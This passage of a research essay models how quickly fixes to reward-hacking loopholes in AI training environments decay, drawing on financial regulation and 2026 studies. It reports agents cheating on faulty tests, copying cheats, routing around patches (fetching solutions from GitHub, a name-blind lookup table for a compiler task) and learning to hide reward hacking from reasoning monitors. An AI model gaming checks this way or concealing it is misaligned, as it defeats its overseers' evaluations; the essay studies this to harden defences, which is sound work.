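Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of developers may depend on the task or the version. An honest agent couldn't pass any of the problems in Vaid's experiments, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore show that cheating can spread quickly under these conditions, but they don't show how often it does in ordinary work.

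### Does a patch survive the next model?

None of these rates measures how long a patch lasts. To measure that, a developer would have to close a known loophole, keep the patched test unchanged and record when a later model first gets round the patch. Few studies seem to record both dates across several generations of models.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a weaker model to help find and repair flaws in a verifier, the program that checks an agent's work, then tests whether the repaired verifier holds up against stronger models. Developers face this problem when a patch written with today's model has to withstand next year's. But the paper compares weaker and stronger models without dating them, so it can show whether a patch holds but not for how many months.

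An audit in the same work suggests why a single patch may not be enough. Researchers told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five sets of tests, without showing them the verifiers' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), with 3,632 successful cheats in all, or nearly nine per vulnerable task. Many of the cheats on a given task may have used the same route, but the researchers found enough variety to conclude that blocking one exploit can leave others open.

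Anthropic's improvement from 39% to 3.1% doesn't show how long patches last, because the model itself changed and Anthropic didn't report how long any particular fix had lasted. Gray Swan runs new models on scenarios it keeps private, so its tracker could eventually show how cheating changes on a fixed set of tasks. To show patch decay, Gray Swan would also need to record which loopholes in those tasks had been closed, and when.

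## Can financial evidence forecast patch decay in AI?

Financial evidence can probably help forecast which AI patches will fail first, but it can't show when they will fail. How long a patch lasts depends on how many times AI systems try to get round it and how often an attempt succeeds, and the financial studies measured neither. A simple model shows how much those two numbers matter.

### A simple model

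The model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a developer patches many loopholes on the same day. A share *s* of the patches have no usable bypass. Against each of the others, models make *n* independent attempts a week, and each attempt has the same small probability *p* of finding a usable bypass. A patch survives one attempt with probability 1 − p and nt attempts with probability (1 − p)^(nt), which is almost exactly e^(−npt) when *p* is small. The share of patches still holding after *t* weeks is therefore

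s + (1 − s)e^(−npt).

The table assumes that 40% of patches have no bypass. The rest fail with a half-life of ln 2/(np), which is about 6.9 weeks if *n* is 100 and *p* is 0.001. If a later model makes ten times as many attempts and each is twice as likely to succeed, the half-life falls to about 2.4 days.

| Time since the patches | Patches holding at np = 0.1 a week | Patches holding at np = 2 a week |
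|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 94% | 48% |
| 4 weeks | 80% | 40% |
| 26 weeks | 44% | 40% |

Faster searching makes patches fail sooner, but the share that still hold never falls below *s*. Early results are a poor guide to where the decline will stop. If 5.7% of patches fail in the first week, *s* could be 40% with np at 0.1, or 90% with np at 0.84. After half a year, 44% of patches would still hold in the first case and 90% in the second.

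### Gains, costs and capability

A firm or model that finds a bypass may not use it. Suppose it does so only if it would gain more than it would lose, and let *u* be the share of discovered bypasses that meet this condition. Patches then fail at the rate *npu*. If half the bypasses are worth using, the half-life in the slow case doubles to 13.9 weeks. A patch counts towards *s* if none of its bypasses are worth using.

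A larger incentive raises *u* and can lower *s*. In a firm it probably raises *n* too, since people search harder when there is more to gain. Greater capability raises *p*. It can also lower *s*, because a stronger model may carry out a bypass that no earlier model could, and it can make a bypass easier to use.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether models follow a rule of this kind, though the choice was about helping another agent, not cheating. An agent could either collect a small reward for itself or pay for information that would protect a teammate. Paying benefited the agent only if its share of the team's reward exceeded 0.35 plus the cost of the information, so at a cost of 0.10 it needed a share above 0.45. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra paid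 in 0 of 405 decisions just below that point and 404 of 405 just above it.

Fable 5 didn't follow the rule. It paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, even though it could identify which option had the higher payoff. So some models follow the gain-and-cost condition almost exactly when someone states the payoffs, but a forecaster can't assume that the next model will.

### What AI tests say about the inputs

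A large training run can easily supply the attempts in the example. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, each a set of tasks with a program that scores them. Every one to three days, they audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. If the sessions were spread evenly and no audit repeated another's sessions, each environment had roughly 160 to 4,800 sessions a week. Most of those sessions were ordinary work rather than searches for a loophole, so these counts overstate *n* somewhat.

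For *s* and *p*, the best available figures come from *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Claude Opus 5 was told to cheat on 102 programming tasks and had three attempts at each, before and after a weaker model had repaired the verifiers. The results include both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of tasks that fell at least once. If every task with a bypass has the same *p*, then

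share of attempts = (1 − s)p, and share of tasks = (1 − s)[1 − (1 − p)³].

Solving the two equations gives the last two columns of the table.

| Opus 5's attacks | Successful attempts | Tasks broken | Implied *p* | Implied *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 69.9% | 87.3% | 0.79 | 12% |
| After the repairs | 12.1% | 17.6% | 0.66 | 82% |
| After the repairs, with the verifier's code to read | 63.1% | 71.6% | 0.88 | 28% |

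On these figures, the repairs worked mainly by removing bypasses, since the remaining ones were nearly as easy to find as before. But an attacker who could read the verifier's code still broke most of the tasks, so *s* depends on what the attacker knows as well as on the patch. A model in training usually can't read the code, but it gets a score after every attempt, and from thousands of these scores it may learn a good deal about what the verifier checks.

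The 82% is probably too high even for an attacker without the code, because three attempts are too few to distinguish a patch with no bypass from one whose bypass is hard to find. If a bypass works one time in ten, all three attempts would fail 73% of the time. At 100 attempts a week, a patch with such a bypass would have a half-life of about 12 hours.

Patches also differ in how hard they are to get round, which changes the shape of the decline. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts at mathematics problems and at jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as in the simple model. The average over many problems shrank much more slowly, because the hardest problems were still unsolved after the easy ones had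 been solved.

The same thing would happen with a mixed set of patches. Suppose models make 100 attempts a week, and *p* is 0.01 for half the patches and 0.0001 for the rest. After one week, 68% would still hold. A forecaster who fitted a single exponential to that week would expect 2% to hold after ten weeks, but 45% would.

Attempts aren't independent either, so simply counting them makes decay look faster than it is. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, point out that models of the same generation tend to think of the same attacks. If 100 attempts a week contain only ten different ideas, the half-life in the slow case is closer to 69 weeks than to 6.9.

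The effect of capability is the least settled input. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, and found that the gap was smaller for stronger models but never zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, but a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. It couldn't rule out that cheating had only moved to harder tasks.

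Both studies measure a mixture of *p* and *u*, so they can't show whether stronger models find fewer bypasses or use fewer of those they find. In SocioHack, practice clearly improved a model's ability to find loopholes. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on historical rules and tested it on unfamiliar ones with planted loopholes. At best, the share it found was over 15 percentage points higher than that found by models trained directly on the unfamiliar rules. A developer's new model may therefore start with a higher *p* against a patch that no model has yet attacked.

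### Which inputs finance can supply

| Input | Financial evidence | Use in an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a bypass exists | Firms moved fastest when a substitute already existed | List the substitutes before patching |
| Cost of using it | Set-up costs kept small banks out, while copying was cheap | The form of the decision rule, but not the amounts |
| Gain from using it | More money usually brought more evasion, though not in proportion | Direction only |
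| Attempts per week | Failed attempts left no record | None |
| Probability of success | Unknown for the same reason | None |
| Effect of capability | No measure of how good a bank was at finding loopholes | None |

The measured lags in finance can't fill the three empty rows, because each lag gives only the product of *n* and *p*. An average lag of ten weeks implies that *np* is 0.1, which fits both 100 attempts a week with a one-in-1,000 chance each and one attempt a week with a one-in-ten chance. If a training run makes 1,000 attempts a week, the half-life is about five days in the first case and a little over an hour in the second.

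Only the method of reasoning about costs carries over from finance to AI. Manela could infer what a capital rule cost banks from what they paid to avoid it, because conduit paper had a market price. A model pays no money for a bypass, so the nearest equivalent is the reward it could have earned honestly in the time it spent cheating. A developer can measure that by running both honest and cheating attempts.

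### Profit and training reward

Bankers use loopholes to make money, but two studies suggest that models that have finished training don't respond to gains as people do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes to find out which ones each model preferred. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges favoured the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the equivalent figure to 76.8%.

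The other study, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), found that changing the units of the payoffs, with no consequence for anyone, shifted one model's rate of cooperation by as much as 64 percentage points. Five models moved in different and often opposite directions. In people, higher stakes usually have modest effects, which tend to go in the same direction for a given game. An elasticity measured on banks would be a poor guide to models that respond so inconsistently.

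A model in training doesn't need to want anything, because training reinforces whatever scores well, much as a market rewards a profitable scheme whatever its inventor intended. But the effect of a larger reward depends on the training method, so the financial elasticities still can't be used to forecast patch decay in AI.

One common method takes a group of answers to the same task, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. If five honest answers score 10 and one cheat scores 20, the cheat's adjusted score is 2.24. If the cheat scores 1,000 instead, its adjusted score is still 2.24. Under this method, once the cheat has appeared, its adjusted score depends on whether it beats the honest answers, not on how much it beats them by.

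### Fines, reputation and warnings

Firms that game a rule risk fines and lost customers. In He's simulation, both directly reduced a firm's profits. An AI reward has no such deductions unless a developer adds them, so relying on financial evidence might lead us to overestimate how long patches will last in AI.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether theories of human crime apply to AI agents. They gave five models 20 coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, so honest code couldn't pass every test. In half the runs, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every file change. Criminologists would expect the warning to reduce cheating, but it had no significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment wasn't very sensitive, because two Claude models never cheated and a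 warning couldn't lower their rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs.

Another change to the instructions worked far better. Ozer and Nti added one sentence stating that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and none of seven models cheated in 280 further runs. Banks don't usually abandon a profitable scheme because a rule has been clarified. For models that have finished training, a clearly worded patch could therefore outlast anything in the financial record, the opposite of what the usual objection about missing deterrence would suggest. However, the added sentence also told the models which of two conflicting instructions to follow, so the result is weak evidence about a model that still earns reward by cheating.

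Developers can respond to the objection by adding penalties to the reward. But a penalty works only on cheating that somebody detects, and larger penalties did little to reduce the number of loopholes found in SocioHack.

### Search at machine speed

Financial lags include the time that lawyers and managers need, so they are not directly comparable with lags in AI. Measuring how long a patch lasts in attempts instead of weeks would make the two comparable, but nobody has counted the attempts in finance.

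Rule-makers can also speed up. Besides testing its drafts with AI models, a legislature could give its own drafters exclusive use of the strongest models for some months, or ban a whole activity except under licence. A specialist tribunal could hear disputes in days. Each of these steps would raise *s*, lower *p* for everyone outside government, or shorten the time a loophole stays open.

The earlier formula for the regulatory cycle, A/(A + R), shows how much faster the repairs would have to be. In the fast case above, patches that have a bypass are bypassed after 3.5 days on average (A). If the authorities take ten weeks to close each loophole (R), the rules work about 5% of the time. That share would rise to 30% if repairs took eight days, as when British ministers once stopped a disclosed tax scheme, and to 78% if a developer could fix a reward in one day.

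Law could therefore survive faster loophole discovery, but probably more through better drafting than quicker repairs, because few legislatures can act within a day. Courts and agencies may also adopt the new tools more slowly than the firms they regulate. If they do adapt, the old lags become an even worse basis for forecasting, since they come from institutions that hadn't.

### Copying between firms and shared weights

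Schemes can spread slowly among banks. Trust-preferred securities, for example, took about nine years to become common. In AI, a bypass may go from first use to general use almost immediately, because every copy of a trained model has the same weights.

Even a single model tends to repeat a successful cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models played a series of games with a memory of earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the planted exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. A forecast for AI should therefore assume that a patch will stop working soon after a model is first rewarded for bypassing it, whereas in finance a rule may lose its effect slowly after the first successful bypass.

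Fixes can spread quickly too. When Zhong and colleagues hardened a set of programming tasks, the program repairing each verifier could borrow patches from the others. The final verifier for one task combined defences from 13 other tasks and contained none written for that task. Mistakes spread the same way. One round of repairs corrected a defence that blocked honest solutions, but a later round copied the faulty version back from other tasks. Shared weights and shared patches speed up both exploitation and defence, and the evidence doesn't show which gains more.

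### An overseer who can retrain the agent

An AI developer can directly change a model's habits, whereas a bank supervisor can fine bankers or bar them from the industry but can't directly change theirs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a language model that tended towards reward hacking in early experiments. Its developers added training data meant to correct this. They also had a separate "hack agent" search the training environments for exploits, fixed what it found, and repeated the process until it could find no more in any environment.

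In the simple model, the new training data would lower *u* and the repairs would raise *s*, so patches could last much longer than any financial lag suggests. But the hack agent's failure shows only that this agent could find no more hacks. A model that loses reward whenever somebody catches it may also learn to avoid being caught, so a patch can appear to work after it has failed. Ozer and Nti cite a 2025 study in which models learned to hide reward hacking from monitors that read their reasoning.

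Retraining also makes it harder to forecast when a patch will stop working, because it changes the agent. The comparable case in finance would be a bank whose staff all changed their habits at once, and no financial study follows one.

### Which patches fail first, and when

An order of failure is much easier to forecast than a set of dates. Take two patches that each have a bypass and face the same number of attempts. If the chance of success per attempt is 0.002 for the first and 0.0005 for the second, the first patch will fail before the second with probability

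0.002/(0.002 + 0.0005) = 80%.

The number of attempts, *n*, cancels out, as does any gain in capability that multiplies both chances equally. A forecaster can therefore rank the patches without knowing *n*, as long as new models don't make one bypass much easier and leave the other as hard as before.

Predicting when a patch will decay requires estimates of all the inputs. If *n* is between 160 and 4,800 sessions a week in the Avalon training run and *p* is between 0.0001 and 0.001, the half-life could be anything from one day to ten months.

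The financial evidence about substitutes suggests a first rule for the ranking: a patch will fail early if it leaves open another route to the same reward. In one example from Zarov and colleagues, agents had been copying the published solutions to a set of programming tasks from the projects' version histories. After the developers removed the solutions from the histories, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit fetched them from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others 0.05. Anyone who had checked where else the solutions were available could have predicted this route.

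In another environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The sample programs were public, so an agent could store the right outputs and look them up. To prevent this, the environment also tested each compiler on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent built a lookup table that ignored names and spacing, and it matched all 518 altered programs. The agent scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. The table missed 98.6% of the time when the code's structure was changed, but Zarov and colleagues say that only freshly generated programs would fix the problem completely.

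From such cases they conclude that a patch should enforce the property the developer wants, not just block a known way to cheat. This fits the financial evidence on equal treatment of close substitutes, but they drew the conclusion after seeing which fixes had failed. Their published table gives the number of environments with each kind of flaw but not how long each fix lasted, so readers can't tell from it how much longer the broader fixes held.

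Some patches can't succeed. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. An ordinary deletion leaves the same traces inside the test system, so no verifier there could tell the two apart. A forecaster should rank such patches as the most likely to fail, whatever the reward for evading them.

Researchers have methods for forecasting rare behaviour as use of a model grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk for a sample of queries and uses it to calculate the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds a danger threshold. If 99.9% of queries are below the threshold, the chance that at least one in 1,000 exceeds it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. These methods handle a larger *n*, but they assume that future queries resemble past ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*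 (2025) acknowledges that an adversary may adapt its queries to the model. A model in training poses the same difficulty because it adapts its attempts to the patch.

### A test on the next model

A developer with good logs could find out whether financial evidence improves forecasts. For every patch, the log would need these entries.

| Entry | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|
| Date and exact version of the patch | A later version may be weaker |
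| Other routes to the same reward, listed in advance | Tests the financial evidence on substitutes |
| Attempts per week, including failures | Measures *n* |
| Reward for the old cheat and for the best honest attempt | Measures the incentive |
| Model version and its score on a separate capability test | Lets the forecast extend to a new model |
| Date and route of the first bypass | Gives the outcome |

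The first entry matters because repairs don't always improve a patch. Zhong and colleagues tested the same set of attacks against successive versions of a verifier, after relaxing the parts that blocked honest work. The second version let through 2% of the attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro had devised without hints, the fifth 61%, and the eighth and later versions none.

Their test also shows why the attacking model must be able to respond to the patch. The attacks were written once and never revised to suit the new defences. There were also only 49 of these unhinted attacks, so even if the defences blocked them all, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. At that rate, with 1,000 attempts a week, a patch would have a half-life of about two hours.

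For the analysis, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a template. It models the step at which an agent makes a certain move in a game, and keeps the agents that never make it in the data as "not yet by step 20". Applied to patches, let h(t) be the chance that a patch which has held so far fails in week *t*. The equation is

ln[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α(t) + βX,

where α(t) lets the risk change with the patch's age, X contains the entries in the log and β measures how much each one matters. A patch that is still holding after 26 weeks enters as "at least 26 weeks", which avoids the bias in the financial record towards rules that somebody evaded.

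Developers are likely to replace patches that look weak, so treating patches replaced early like any other unbroken patches would make patches seem more durable than they are. Developers could keep a frozen copy of every old version and keep attacking it in a separate test.

The developer would fit the equation on older models and write down forecasts for the next model before testing that model against the frozen patches. The developer should compare three forecasts. The first would use only the past average failure rate, and the second would add the number of attempts and the model's capability. The third would also include the variables suggested by finance, which are the available substitutes, the reward at stake and the effort needed to use the bypass.

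One score would measure how well the forecast predicts the order in which patches fail, and another how well it predicts when they fail. The first would be the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, counting only pairs in which one patch failed before the other. Guessing would get 50%. The second would test whether about half the patches with a forecast 50% chance of failing by a certain week had failed by then. If the forecast ranks 70% of pairs correctly with the financial variables and 60% without them, those variables have improved its prediction of the order, but its dates could still be badly wrong.

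Results from one generation of models would be weak evidence, because patches in the same environment tend to share flaws and one new trick might break thirty of them in a day. The developer should count environments as well as patches and repeat the exercise with several new models. Someone who won't see the results should draw up the list of substitutes, so that hindsight can't influence it.
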